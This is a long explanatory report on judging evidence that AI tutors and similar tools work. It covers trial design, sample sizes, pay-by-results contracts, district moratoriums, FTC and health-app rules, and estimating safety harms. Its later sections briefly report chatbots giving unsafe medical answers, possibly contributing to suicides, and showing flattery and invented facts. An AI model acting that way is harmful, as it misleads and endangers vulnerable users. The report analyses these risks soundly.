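Vendors can get results even faster by giving a new version to a random share of their users. With 100,000 users split evenly between the old and new versions, a simple comparison could detect a difference of about 0.02 standard deviations within days.

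In that time, they can easily measure only short-term results, such as whether users return the next day or get the next question right with the tutor still open. The plain chatbot in the Turkish trial would have passed a test of that kind. Google and Eedi chose a better measure, success on new problems from later topics, but an exam taken months later would be stronger evidence.

These tests also usually compare one version of a product with another. The new version may be better than the old one while both are worse than a textbook. So the tests are most useful when an independent trial has already shown that an earlier version works. A vendor can then check whether people who use an update do at least as well as users of the earlier version on a test taken without the AI a few weeks later. A deployer should also ask to see the results for updates that did worse.

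### What a trial should report about versions

The May 2026 *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* has no separate guideline on model versions among its 33, but it gives advice on them throughout. It says researchers should fix the model version during a trial where they can, because a provider may update it without notice. They should report the model, version, settings and prompts, and describe any changes made during the trial. They should also track how much both groups use AI, since people in the control group can often open a free chatbot. The two groups' software should look the same apart from the AI, or the effect of a better interface may be mistaken for the effect of better teaching. Researchers who tested one model shouldn't draw conclusions about "AI assistance" in general.

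Fixing the model version makes a trial easier to interpret, but it may not suit a deployer. If a vendor updates its tutor every month, a trial with a frozen model tests a version nobody will be able to buy. Google changed models partway through its Sierra Leone trial, so the average result is arguably closer to what a school would experience. For a buying decision, it is often better to let the product update as usual and keep a dated log of the changes.

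The guidelines also grade how far outsiders can check a study. At the lowest level, researchers disclose what they did. Next, they share their data and materials, and then someone independent verifies that these are complete. At the highest level, others repeat the analysis or the study. A vendor's white paper often stops at the first level. This matters because, according to research cited in the guidelines, when studies in the social and behavioural sciences are repeated, the effect is typically less than half its original size.

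The advice on sample size is less suitable for schools. Where a field has no benchmarks, the guidelines suggest planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 SD. Detecting an effect of that size at their strict 0.5% significance threshold takes roughly 170 to 300 people in each group. Education has benchmarks, and detecting its median effect of 0.10 SD at the same threshold would take about 2,700 people in each group. A tutoring trial planned around the suggested figure would miss most benefits worth having. The guidelines are also new, and nobody has tested whether following them produces better studies.

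### Letting chance decide who goes first

A deployer can run its own trial instead of waiting for someone else's. Districts often introduce software in stages because training and devices are limited. If a random draw decides the order, the rollout becomes an experiment. The trial at 19 universities worked this way.

A district could do it as follows:

1. List the classes that will get the tutor, and pair those with similar scores last year.
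2. Write down the main test, its date and the method of analysis.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. One class starts in September and the other in February.
4. Give every pupil the same test in January, without AI.
5. Compare the two groups as the coin assigned them, whether or not pupils used the tutor, and adjust for last year's scores.
6. Keep a log of product updates, minutes of use, and any other AI that either group used.

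Nobody misses out for more than a few months, which makes the draw easier to defend to parents. But the comparison ends in February, so the district can't measure the effect of two years' use. Teachers who are waiting may also borrow ideas or log-ins from colleagues, which would make the benefit look smaller.

The district can solve part of the problem by having a third group wait until the following autumn. In the spring, it can compare the second group with the third to test whichever version the vendor is selling by then. Any difference from the January result could still reflect the time of year or the longer wait, but a second positive result would be good evidence that the benefit persists after updates.

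### How many students the test needs

For two equal groups, an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations takes a total of about

4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

students. For an effect of 0.10 SD, that is about 3,100. Adjusting for an earlier test that explains half of the variation in scores roughly halves the number, to about 1,600. Using last year's scores is therefore as good as doubling the size of the trial, and schools usually have them already.

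Randomising whole classes increases the number of students needed. With classes of 25 and a within-class correlation of 0.15, the earlier formula for classes multiplies the number by 1 + 24 × 0.15 = 4.6, so the trial would need about 14,400 students in 577 classes. Adjusting for scores on an earlier test that explains half of the variation both within and between classes would reduce this to about 7,200 students in 289 classes, which is still more than most districts have in a year group.

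The next table shows the smallest effect that a district has an 80% chance of detecting, with that adjustment.

| Students in the test | Randomised one by one | Randomised in classes of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.13 SD | 0.27 SD |
| 3,000 | 0.07 SD | 0.16 SD |
| 10,000 | 0.04 SD | 0.09 SD |

Randomising individual pupils is much more efficient, and practical when each pupil has a separate log-in and uses the tutor for homework or revision. The Medly trial randomised this way and blocked the control pupils' access to the relevant lessons. Individual randomisation works less well when a teacher builds the tool into lessons for the whole class.

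A small district with 1,000 students in 40 classes would have a margin of error of about ±0.19 SD. That is too wide to confirm a typical benefit, but an estimate of zero would rule out a vendor's promise of 0.30 SD. Several districts could also hold the same draw and pool their results.

### Paying the vendor by results

Some districts try to avoid the problem by making the vendor share the risk. The National Student Support Accelerator's *Outcomes-Based Contracting for Tutoring* describes contracts in which part of the payment depends on measures of success that the district sets. The Center for Outcomes Based Contracting's *Our Impact* page lists 46 such contracts in 2025, worth $28 million, with 42% of that money dependent on results. The centre promotes these contracts, and its figures include human tutoring as well as software.

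Duval County in Florida signed a contract in 2024 with Amira, an AI tutor that listens to children read aloud. Jacobson (2026), in *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says*, reports that the contract covered about 2,600 pupils in grades 2 to 4 who were reading below grade level, and that half of the $100,000 price depended on their progress. More than 1,200 pupils met their goals for reading fluency, a better result than expected under the contract.

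Children of this age become more fluent in a normal year of school, so the number of pupils who met their goals doesn't show how many of them Amira helped. If 1,100 of those pupils would have met their goals anyway, Amira helped about 100. If 700 would have, it helped about 500.

Choosing pupils because of their low scores makes this worse, since some of them had a bad day on the first test. Suppose a group scores 1 SD below average one spring, and scores in successive years have a correlation of 0.8. With no extra help, the group will score about 0.8 SD below average the following year. The group would appear to have gained 0.2 SD on their classmates, which is more than the true effect of most programmes.

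A Texas contract for online tutoring by humans shows that a reported success can be close to average growth. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Ector County Independent School District*, $940,000 of the $4.7 million price depended on outcomes. One of the two providers reported that 51% of its pupils exceeded the 50th percentile for growth in maths, and 51% did so in reading. The 50th percentile is the median growth of pupils who started with similar scores, so about half of pupils should exceed it without any tutoring. The tutoring may still have helped if these pupils would otherwise have fallen behind, but the 51% figure can't show whether it did.

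A fair comparison group can separate a vendor's contribution from pupils' ordinary growth. FutureEd's *What Happens When Tutoring and EdTech Vendors’ Pay Depends on Student Results?* describes an evaluation that the Center for Outcomes Based Contracting commissioned from WestEd. WestEd compared pupils who scored just low enough to qualify for help with nearly identical pupils who scored just too high to get it. This comparison worked for only four of the ten programmes. In others, schools had filled spare places with higher-scoring pupils or hadn't got eligible pupils to attend. Three of the four showed gains, and the fourth had lasted only about two months.

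One of the three was an AI reading tutor. According to *Cultivating a Culture of Continuous Improvement through Outcomes Based Contracting*, a set of slides by Lenthe, Jackson and Gazdick, second graders assigned to the tutor were 28 percentage points more likely to reach proficiency, but older pupils did not benefit. The slides don't name the product or the district, but the year and grades match Duval's contract with Amira, and one of the presenters works for Duval.

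The result for second graders is encouraging but hard to take at face value. If scores follow a bell curve and the earlier test explains half of their variation, a rise of 28 points implies an effect of at least 0.5 SD. The result also comes from only one of three grades and applies to pupils near the cutoff, not to the weakest readers. The lack of any benefit in the older grades matters just as much for the contract, because a district that pays for every pupil who meets a goal will also pay for older pupils' ordinary growth.

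These contracts may do more good by getting pupils to use the software. In the programme on the slides, 73.8% of pupils completed at least three-quarters of the planned sessions. In Utah, Jacobson reports that only 249 of 8,036 at-risk pupils used Amira for the recommended time. But each district in WestEd's evaluation also received about $80,000 worth of coaching, nearly the full price of Duval's contract. FutureEd notes that the evaluation can't separate the effect of the contracts from that of the coaching.

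A better contract would base payment on the difference in test scores between pupils who got the tool first and those who waited, counting everyone in the first group and using a test the vendor didn't write. It also has to allow for chance. Suppose a district with 40 classes pays a bonus whenever the estimated gain is above 0.10 SD. A product with no effect would earn the bonus about 15% of the time, and one with a true effect of exactly 0.10 SD would miss it half the time. Payments that rise gradually with the estimate, or a test shared by several districts, would make the bonus depend less on chance.

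## How much proof to require before adoption

After correcting a vendor's figure for funding and chance, and allowing for changes to the product, a deployer usually has a modest estimate with a wide margin of error, as with Google's tutor in Sierra Leone. Whether that is enough depends on the standard of proof, or how strong the evidence must be before the deployer acts on it. People who accept the same trial results still disagree about what that standard should be.

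### Four answers

The most cautious answer is to wait for a good independent trial. Robert Carroll, who chairs the New York State Assembly's committee on education technology, takes a similar view. In the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026), he calls for evidence-based practices in the early grades instead of "experimenting on children with rapidly evolving technology". Most earlier software looked promising and then made little difference, which supports his view. Pupils also can't refuse a tool their teacher assigns, and the Turkish pupils didn't notice that the plain chatbot had lowered their exam scores. Vendors know their products best and profit from selling them, so it seems fair for them to bear the burden of proof.

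Nobody can test whether a tool helps its users until some people use it, so if every school district refuses to experiment, the trials they are waiting for will never happen. The AI Moratorium Coalition, a group of New York teachers, parents and students, objects even to small pilots in high schools. It said they treat students as "guinea pigs and unpaid beta testers", according to K-12 Dive. Part of its complaint was that the pilots lacked clear evaluations and a way to opt out, and a well-designed trial could provide both.

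A second answer is to ask for proof in proportion to the stakes. A lesson planner should not need as much proof as an app for depression. Stephen Aguilar, of the University of Southern California's Center for Generative AI and Society, suggests that schools first ask how many mistakes they will accept, and of what types, in return for what the tool is meant to achieve. In Piedmont Exedra's *California schools debate how much AI belongs in classrooms* (2026), he says that this conversation too often happens only after something has gone wrong. Large education trials often cost more than £500,000, according to the University of York (2019), so nobody can run one for every product. The weakness of this approach is that people have to judge the stakes in advance and may underestimate them, since a homework chatbot can seem harmless even though pupils may let it do the practice for them.

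Others would adopt a system now and test it while using it. In *What a Year of Generative AI in Real Classrooms Is Teaching Us* (2026), Jennifer Bronson of Accelerate, a US non-profit that funds research on tutoring, describes ten AI tools used in classrooms. For nine of them, outside researchers are comparing users with similar non-users. Bronson reports that use of the same product varied widely between schools. In one North Carolina district, 98.5% of eligible students registered for a reading tool but only 28% used it, while 52% used it in a Georgia district. Neither district could have predicted its figure from a trial elsewhere.

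However, Bronson had no results on learning by July 2026. If a district adopts a tool on the promise of later evidence, the study may never finish, or every class may have the tool before it does, leaving no classes without it for comparison. "Test while using" therefore needs a comparison group from the first day and a licence that ends on a set date unless the results justify renewing it.

The last answer is to let users decide. In *Pharmaceutical Freedom* (2017), the philosopher Jessica Flanigan argues that adults have a right to choose their own medical treatments and that regulators should inform patients rather than forbid treatments. In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman found that far fewer new drugs reached Americans after a 1962 law required proof that they worked, and he judged that this loss outweighed the benefit of keeping out useless drugs. Later researchers disputed how much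 of the fall the law had caused. Some people may also gain a great deal from a product whose average effect is zero, and they may know that they do.

This works best for adults who spend their own money on something whose results they can see. It works much less well for learning, because users are poor judges of how much they have learned. It also fits schools badly, because pupils don't choose the tutor they are assigned. Few people in education want to leave the decision entirely to children, but some would leave it to teachers. *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that New York's draft policy of March 2026 left decisions about most student use of AI to teachers. The city withdrew the draft after a backlash.

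### The pauses in New York and Los Angeles

On 2 September 2026, New York City announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI for the nearly 600,000 pupils from preschool to eighth grade. Teachers may still plan lessons with AI, and the policy makes exceptions for assistive technology and multilingual learners. Up to 50,000 high school students can take part in five pilots. Los Angeles went further the same day and blocked generative AI on district devices for all of its roughly 378,000 students. Until then, students aged 13 or over could use approved tools after some training, according to K-12 Dive.

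Both districts had banned ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23 and softened their positions within months, before the Turkish trial began. They have now changed direction twice, and for most of that time they had hardly any evidence about how ChatGPT affects learning.

There is still a reasonable case for a pause. Few good studies of AI tools come from US schools, and many primary school pupils left to use an AI reading tutor alone never opened it. Young children would therefore probably lose little learning from a year without such tools. In *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026), Meg Leta Jones, who studies technology and families at Georgetown University, says that AI's effects on students are largely untested and that a moratorium might give people time to work out how to build safe products. But she would prefer schools or communities to decide, rather than whole districts.

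A pause alone doesn't produce evidence about benefits. New York's pause covers entire grades at once, so there are no similar pupils with AI to compare them with. Pupils can also use chatbots at home, and some AI is hard to avoid even at school. Google's search engine now summarises results with AI by default, and Los Angeles simply told students not to interact with the summaries. Candidates for Chicago's school board are signing a pledge to demand a three-year moratorium, according to Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026). Without a trial, Chicago would learn little more from a three-year pause than from a one-year pause.

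New York's pilots could help build evidence, and Erin Mote, who heads the non-profit InnovateEDU, welcomed them for that reason. But the details are not encouraging. According to New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, any high school may apply, the district will review applications case by case, and it is still developing a "limited evaluation plan". Schools that apply are likely to be keener than those that don't, which could bias any comparison between them. The district could avoid this by choosing at random among suitable applicants and testing students at both the schools it chooses and those it doesn't.

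Even then, the effects might be too small to detect. Students will use Quill, a writing tool, for 15 minutes a week, or about six hours over 25 weeks. At the rate of gain in the Tennessee trial of Khanmigo, six hours would add about 0.045 SD. If 10,000 students used Quill, another 10,000 waited, and the district randomised whole classes, the trial could not reliably detect an effect smaller than about 0.06 SD, under the previous section's assumptions. A finding of "no significant effect" may therefore arrive shortly before an advisory group's recommendations are due in April 2027, and people may misread it as proof that the tools don't work.

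The mayor's announcement also includes a promise that the city will review all its classroom technology for instructional impact. The district's approval process currently covers only privacy and security, according to its own page, so a tool can be approved without evidence that it helps pupils learn. The district says it is committed to building the capacity to evaluate effectiveness.

### Evidence other than trials

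Some critics think schools already give trials too much weight. Natalia Kucirkova and Michael Levine, who have both helped design educational products, argued in a 2024 opinion piece for The Hechinger Report that randomised trials are too expensive for some products and not always appropriate. They propose a new evidence tier for research and design done with teachers. They would also penalise false claims and have an independent body give each product a quality score that covers safety, cost and teaching value as well as results.

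Bellwether's *Signals of Quality in AI-Powered Ed Tech Tools* (2026) notes that trials of AI tools are often unavailable and can take years. It suggests that buyers look at whether a tool keeps students doing the thinking, whether it fits existing lessons, how the vendor checks the AI's answers, and whether the company is likely to survive. The last point mattered in Los Angeles in 2024, when AllHere, the maker of the city's student chatbot, collapsed three months after the launch.

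These checks can rule out bad products quickly, and teachers may foresee the low use that has spoiled many trials. But the checks can't establish that a product works. The guarded tutor in Turkey was carefully designed, yet it didn't measurably raise exam scores. A combined quality score could hide the absence of any learning behind strong marks for privacy and design. It would be better to report each quality separately and require a pass on the ones that matter most.

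### What advertisers must be able to prove

Outside education, US law already sets a standard for benefit claims. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, expects companies to have evidence for an objective claim before they make it. For health claims, including those for apps, they need "competent and reliable scientific evidence". According to the FTC staff's 2022 *Health Products Compliance Guidance*, this generally means randomised trials on people.

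The staff expect a trial to have a control group and a plan written in advance. Researchers should analyse everyone they assigned, report every outcome, and adjust for the number of outcomes tested. The benefit should be statistically significant and large enough to matter. The guidance sets no minimum number of trials, but it gives extra weight to a second trial run by independent researchers. Customer surveys are never sufficient evidence of a benefit.

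The guidance requires much stronger evidence than many vendors offer schools. In one of its examples, a protein shake did no better than a placebo overall, but in an unplanned comparison it seemed to help the patients with the mildest arthritis. The maker can't advertise that benefit. In another, the maker of a brain-training program cites a medical institution's advice to keep mentally active. The advice may be sound, but the maker has to test its own program. By the same reasoning, an AI tutor's maker couldn't rely on general research showing that feedback helps pupils learn.

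The guidance isn't law, and industry lawyers dislike it. Kelley Drye's *Misguided* argues that it replaced a flexible standard with a requirement for trials. Keller and Heckman's *FTC's Clinical Trial Requirement Threatens Food Claim Rules* points to a 1972 case, under which the evidence needed depends on factors such as the type of product and claim. Those factors also include the consequences if the claim is false and the cost of getting evidence, so the older rule also ties the proof required to the stakes. Courts have sometimes agreed with the lawyers. The lawyer Todd Harrison (2017) reports that, in a case against Bayer, a federal court rejected the government's demand for blinded, placebo-controlled trials and held that "something less may do".

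The FTC has applied the broader rule to AI, bringing more than a dozen cases in 2025 over exaggerated or invented AI capabilities, according to *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (Fleischaker, 2026). Many concerned claims made to businesses, so a vendor can't escape the rule by selling only to organisations. The case closest to a school's concerns involved Workado, which sold a detector of AI-written text. Workado claimed the detector was over 98% accurate across all types of text (Federal Register, 2025), but an FTC official said that it "did no better than a coin toss". The FTC's final order bars the company from making claims about the effectiveness of such products unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them.

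Enforcement continued in 2026. Growth Cave settled in January over its AI marketing, and in August the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 over an AI advertising service. The agency did set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025, as Everything-PR notes, but that case concerned a writing tool that could produce fake reviews, not an unproven benefit.

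None of these cases tested whether pupils learned anything, and the FTC acts only after a company has made its claim. Penalties can also be small. The settlement with Air AI, a start-up accused of misleading small businesses, included an $18 million judgment, but its operators will pay only $50,000 because they can't afford the rest, according to CFO Dive. A vendor can also avoid the rule by saying only that teachers love its product. A district gets more protection by writing the standard into its contract and requiring the vendor to list each benefit it claims and hand over the evidence it had when it made the claim.

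### Health apps, drugs and devices

Health systems, much like school districts, have to decide which digital products to pay for. In Britain, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) publishes an evidence standards framework for digital health tools. The 2022 version, which also covers AI, sorts tools by what they do. Software that schedules appointments is in the lowest group and doesn't need a study of patients' health. An app that treats or diagnoses a condition is in the highest, and its maker should have a good comparative study, plus evidence that the benefit appears in ordinary use. The framework guides buyers but doesn't license products for sale. NICE can also recommend a promising product for use while its maker gathers more evidence.

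Germany has turned that kind of provisional approval into a formal system. Under a 2019 law, doctors can prescribe apps listed by the federal medicines agency, and public health insurers pay for them. An app whose maker can't yet prove a benefit may be listed provisionally for 12 months, which can be extended by up to another 12. The maker has to meet safety and data protection rules, present early data that make a benefit plausible, and submit an independent institute's plan for a comparative study. If the study fails, the app comes off the list, as several have.

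The deadline is the best part of the German system, and schools could copy it. The system's weakness was that makers could largely set their own prices in the first year, so insurers sometimes paid a great deal for apps that turned out not to work. A 2024 reform tied part of the price to results, starting in 2026. It also extended the scheme to some higher-risk apps, but their makers must prove a medical benefit in a trial before adoption, while lower-risk apps can still be adopted provisionally and tested in use.

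Drugs face the strictest rule. US law requires "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies, which for decades usually meant two successful trials. A 1997 law allowed one trial with supporting evidence, and in February 2026 the heads of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said this would become the default. An ineffective drug is far less likely to succeed by luck in two independent trials than in one, so the change speeds up approval but weakens protection against drugs that don't work.

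"Approved" can mean very different things for medical devices. The riskiest devices need evidence that they are safe and effective. Most others only have to be substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, which often doesn't require a trial on patients. For devices that use AI, the FDA also lets makers agree with it in advance on certain updates and the tests each must pass. A school could ask a tutoring company for the same kind of agreement.

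### Should there be a fixed threshold?

The health economist Karl Claxton made the best-known case against fixed thresholds in *The Irrelevance of Inference* (1999). He argued that a health system should choose whatever has the highest expected benefit after costs, whether or not the difference is statistically significant. If a new treatment will probably do better than the old one but its trial just missed significance, refusing it gives patients the treatment expected to be worse. On this view, uncertainty is a reason to consider gathering more evidence, but only if that evidence could change the decision and is worth more than it costs.

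The philosopher Richard Rudner pointed out in 1953 that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People need more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Heather Douglas extended the argument in 2000 using studies of dioxin, a toxic chemical. Researchers had to decide how to classify ambiguous rat tumours and where to set the significance level, and each choice made them more likely either to miss a real danger or to raise a false alarm.

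These views are closer than they seem. Suppose a tool either works, with a net gain of G, or fails, with a net loss of L. Adopting it has a positive expected value when the probability that it works is greater than

L ÷ (L + G).

If the harm from failure would be a quarter of the benefit from success, a 20% chance of success is enough. If the harm would be nine times the benefit, the deployer needs a 90% chance. Claxton's method therefore leads to Rudner's conclusion, as long as the deployer counts the losses from both errors honestly. Neither view supports using the same 5% significance level for every decision.

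Philosophers disagree about who should weigh the consequences of error. In 1956 Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists could report probabilities and leave decisions to others. That suits a deployer, which knows how each kind of error would affect it. But Douglas's examples show that researchers choose which errors to risk before anyone sees a probability. For example, a vendor that counts only the pupils who finished its course has chosen to risk overstating the benefit rather than understating it.

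The best argument for a fixed threshold is that it gives sellers a reason to test their products. If a district buys whenever the expected benefit exceeds the cost, a vendor with a plausible product can sell it without a trial, and running one could only put the sale at risk. A published requirement gives the vendor a reason to find out whether the product works. The economist Aleksey Tetenov showed in 2016 that such a requirement can also deter sellers of bad products. Suppose a trial costs $500,000 and passing it brings $10 million in profit. If a useless product passes 2.5% of the time, its expected profit is $250,000 before the cost of the trial, so its maker has no reason to run one.

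If a trial costs only $50,000, a vendor can expect a good profit from testing a useless product in the hope that it passes. To deter this, fewer than 0.5% of useless products would have to pass. Cheap, fast trials are good for learning what works, but they need a stricter threshold or a rule that the vendor must publish every trial.

A deployer can publish the minimum evidence it requires from every vendor before considering a purchase, such as one trial with an unaided test and an analysis of everyone assigned the tool. It can then decide whether to buy based on expected benefit, cost and the chance to learn more.

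### What more evidence is worth

Suppose a school district is considering an AI tutor for 10,000 students. The tutor costs $200 per student for one year, including the value of class time, and the district values a learning gain of one standard deviation (SD) at $4,000 per student. The tutor therefore breaks even if it raises learning by 200 ÷ 4,000 = 0.05 SD. After reading the trials, the district expects an effect of 0.04 SD, and its uncertainty about the true effect has a standard deviation of 0.08 SD.

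On average, each student would gain $160 worth of learning for $200. The district would expect to lose $400,000, so on current evidence it shouldn't buy. But there is a 45% chance that the true effect is above 0.05 SD. In those cases it would be above by about 0.06 SD on average, worth $241 per student. Knowing the truth in advance would therefore be worth

0.45 × $241 ≈ $109 per student,

or about $1.1 million for all 10,000. This is the value of perfect information, and the district should never pay more than this for evidence about a one-year purchase.

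Even a rough trial is worth a lot here. In a trial with 1,000 students in 40 classes, the margin of error would be about ±0.19 SD. If the district combines the result with its starting expectation, it should buy when the trial's estimate is above about 0.064 SD. Under that rule, the trial would be worth about $630,000 on average, before its own cost. If the district instead bought only after a significant result, which would take an estimate of about 0.19 SD, the same trial would be worth only about $360,000. Requiring significance therefore loses the district about $270,000, which illustrates Claxton's point, though a public rule might recover some of that by making vendors bring better evidence.

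These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. If the spread were 0.03 SD instead of 0.08, perfect information would be worth about $300,000. The dollar value placed on learning matters even more. Districts pay roughly $32,000 per SD, going by the earlier comparison with ordinary school spending. At that value, the tutor would break even at about 0.006 SD, and the district should buy it immediately. If the expected effect comes from trials in which the tutor replaced ordinary lessons, the district should also leave class time out of the $200 cost, because the effect already reflects the lost lessons.

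A district can require less proof before adopting a tool that is cheap and easy to drop. Suppose a homework tutor costs $30 per student, takes no class time, and has the same expected effect and spread as before. It breaks even at 0.0075 SD, and its expected net benefit is $1.3 million a year. There is a 34% chance that it is worth less than $30 per student, so testing makes sense, but waiting a year for the result would cost far more than testing during use. The district could offer the tutor to 9,500 students and make 500 others wait, at an expected cost of about $65,000 in lost benefit.

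A tool that is hard to remove has the opposite effect. Suppose a third tutor costs $140 per student per year, so it breaks even at 0.035 SD and the district expects to gain $200,000 a year. Under the simple rule, the district should buy it. But the vendor may offer only a three-year contract, or the school may have to rebuild its maths course around the tutor. The table compares three plans, using the same rough trial and ignoring the trial's cost.

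| Plan | Expected net benefit over three years |
|---|---|
| Adopt now and keep it for three years | $0.6 million |
| Test for a year, then adopt for two years if the result is good enough | $1.8 million |
| Adopt now, test during the first year, and drop it if the result is poor | $2.0 million |

By testing first, the district gives up $200,000 but avoids two more years of using a tool that may be doing harm. If it can leave the contract after a year, it should adopt the tool now and test it during that year. Adopting now loses its advantage if removing the tool would cost more than about $450,000, including retraining, new materials and cancelled contracts. A clause that lets the district leave after a year can therefore be worth more than a discount, but only if someone runs the test.

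### What each position would require

The next table applies the four positions to five typical claims. The entries extend the arguments above to these cases, and people who hold the same position could differ on details.

| Claim, stakes and reversibility | Independent trial first | Proof in proportion to stakes | Adopt now and test | Users' choice | Where they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An assistant saves teachers planning time. Low stakes, easy to drop. | A trial of time and lesson quality | A short comparison in a few schools | Start now and check a sample of lessons | Each teacher decides | Only the first requires a full trial |
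| An optional homework tutor raises exam scores. Moderate stakes, easy to drop. | A trial with an unaided exam | One fair trial, and a check that it doesn't give answers away | A random group waits a term, and the licence ends unless results are good | Families decide after seeing all the vendor's results | The first two require a fair trial before use, and the last two allow use now |
| A tutor replaces two maths lessons a week. High stakes, and pupils can't get the year back. | A trial against ordinary lessons | The same | A small randomised pilot before any wider use | Parents may opt in, with ordinary lessons still available | None would impose it on every class now |
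| A platform raises scores across a district under a three-year contract. High cost, hard to remove. | Two trials, including one in similar schools | A trial precise enough to rule out a loss | No purchase without an exit after one year | Schools buy it separately, if at all | None would sign the contract as offered |
| An app treats depression. Serious stakes, and some harm is permanent. | A randomised trial and an independent repeat | A randomised trial on symptoms, plus results from ordinary use | Supervised use with a deadline for proof | Informed adults may try it | None would let the vendor call it proven without a trial |

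## Weighing evidence of benefit against safety evaluations

A tool that probably helps most of its users may still harm a few, so a deployer has to weigh the expected benefit against the results of safety evaluations. The two are hard to compare because trials usually measure an average effect on people, while safety evaluations usually measure how often a system fails on test prompts. Neither measures how many people the tool would help or harm.

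### Averages and failure rates

An average gain of 0.10 SD could mean that every student gains 0.10 SD, or that a fifth of students gain 0.70 SD and the rest lose 0.05 SD. A trial usually can't distinguish these cases, because nobody sees how the same student would have done without the tool.

It is hard to estimate from a failure rate how many people a system has harmed. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026), a blog post on mental health chatbots, describes a study in which 16 doctors graded four chatbots' answers to 222 medical questions. They judged 13.5% of GPT-4o's answers unsafe, compared with 5% of Claude's. This doesn't mean that GPT-4o harmed 13.5% of the people who asked it for medical advice, because real patients may ask easier questions, describe their symptoms badly, or ignore what they read. The comparison between the two models is more useful than either rate alone,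 because both answered the same questions.

A safety test can also leave out the situation that matters most. In *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression* (2026), clinical experts rated 48 conversations between a chatbot and simulated patients and gave 44 of them the top mark for safety. But none of the simulated patients disclosed suicidal thoughts, so the chatbot never had to follow its crisis procedure.

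News reports cover the worst cases, but they can't be used to calculate how often those cases occur. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (2026) found at least three suicides or attempts in which relatives or clinicians believed a chatbot had played a part. These accounts are good reason to take the danger seriously, but they don't show how many other people used the chatbots safely or whether the same thing would have happened without one. According to SmarterArticles, an August 2026 review of 119 research papers catalogued 22 types of mental health harm from chatbots, but concluded that it was unclear how often problems such as flattery and invented facts occur or how they affect users.

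### From a failure rate to expected harm

A deployer also needs to estimate exposure, detection and severity to turn a test result into a number of people harmed. Suppose a district's 10,000 students have a million conversations a year with an AI tutor, and the district worries about how the tutor replies to students who mention self-harm. The expected number of serious harms is the number of conversations multiplied by the other four inputs in the table. The central values and ranges are assumptions chosen to illustrate the calculation.

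| Input | Central value | Plausible range | Serious harms a year across that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations a year | 1 million | Known from logs | 0.1 |
| Share in which a student discloses thoughts of self-harm | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 400 | 0.02 to 0.5 |
| Unsafe replies to such disclosures in tests | 2% | 1% to 4% | 0.05 to 0.2 |
| Unsafe replies that nobody catches in time | 20% | 10% to 40% | 0.05 to 0.2 |
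| Chance that an uncaught reply leads to serious harm | 5% | 0.5% to 50% | 0.01 to 1 |

With the central values, students disclose thoughts of self-harm in 500 conversations, the tutor gives 10 unsafe replies, and staff miss two of them. The district should then expect one serious harm every ten years. It would expect one in 2,000 years if every input were at the favourable end of its range, and 20 a year if every input were at the unfavourable end.

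Halving any of the inputs would halve the expected harm, so lowering the failure rate is always worthwhile. However, on a logarithmic scale, severity accounts for about 60% of the uncertainty in the estimate, exposure for 29%, and the failure rate for only 5%. Running thousands more test prompts would measure the failure rate more precisely but would barely improve the estimate. The district would learn more by counting students' disclosures during a small pilot and finding out what happened to those students afterwards.

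Some pilots already collect part of this information. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* (2026), 8% of participants triggered an automatic safety alert. Staff reviewed every alert within two hours, and none of the participants needed follow-up under the study's criteria. These figures give a rough idea of exposure and staff response times, which a benchmark test can't measure.

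The calculation also leaves out harm that the tutor prevents. A student who won't confide in an adult may confide in a chatbot, which can alert a counsellor. If each of the tutor's 490 safe replies had a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing serious harm, the tutor would prevent about 0.5 harms a year, five times as many as it caused. That chance is as speculative as the severity estimate, but leaving it out would amount to assuming that it is zero. The calculation also excludes gradual harms, such as emotional dependence, which don't result from any single reply.

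### What a trial without serious harm can show

A deployer could avoid some of this guesswork by looking for serious harm in trials, but trials are usually too small. If a tool seriously harms a proportion p of its users, the chance that no one is seriously harmed in a trial with n users is (1 − p)ⁿ. When a trial finds no serious harm, the 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%, approximately 3 ÷ n.

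If 900 treated users show no serious harm, the upper limit is about 3 in 900, or 330 per 100,000. At that rate, about 33 students in a district of 10,000 would be seriously harmed. The true figure could well be zero, but the trial can't establish that. Lowering the limit to 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 treated users with no serious harm.

In real trials, some people would also come to serious harm without the AI system, which makes any harm it causes harder to detect. Suppose one person in 1,000 would have a psychiatric emergency during the study, and a chatbot doubles that risk. Researchers would need about 23,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. No trial of an AI tutor or therapy chatbot described here comes close to that size. For rare harms, a deployer has to rely on system tests, records of near misses, and monitoring after release.

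### What tutors corrected in the Google and Eedi trial

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* measured both learning and safety. For seven weeks in May and June 2025, pupils who got a maths question wrong received either a pre-written hint or a chat with a tutor. The platform randomly decided whether an experienced teacher ran each chat alone or checked messages drafted by Google's LearnLM.

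The teachers sent 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged. They edited or rewrote the other 926, most often because of pacing (44%). LearnLM tended to keep asking questions after a pupil had found the answer, which frustrated some pupils. Another 34% of the changes made a message clearer or more accurate, and about 20% adjusted its tone. When the teachers later reviewed the changed drafts, they found five factual errors and nothing harmful.

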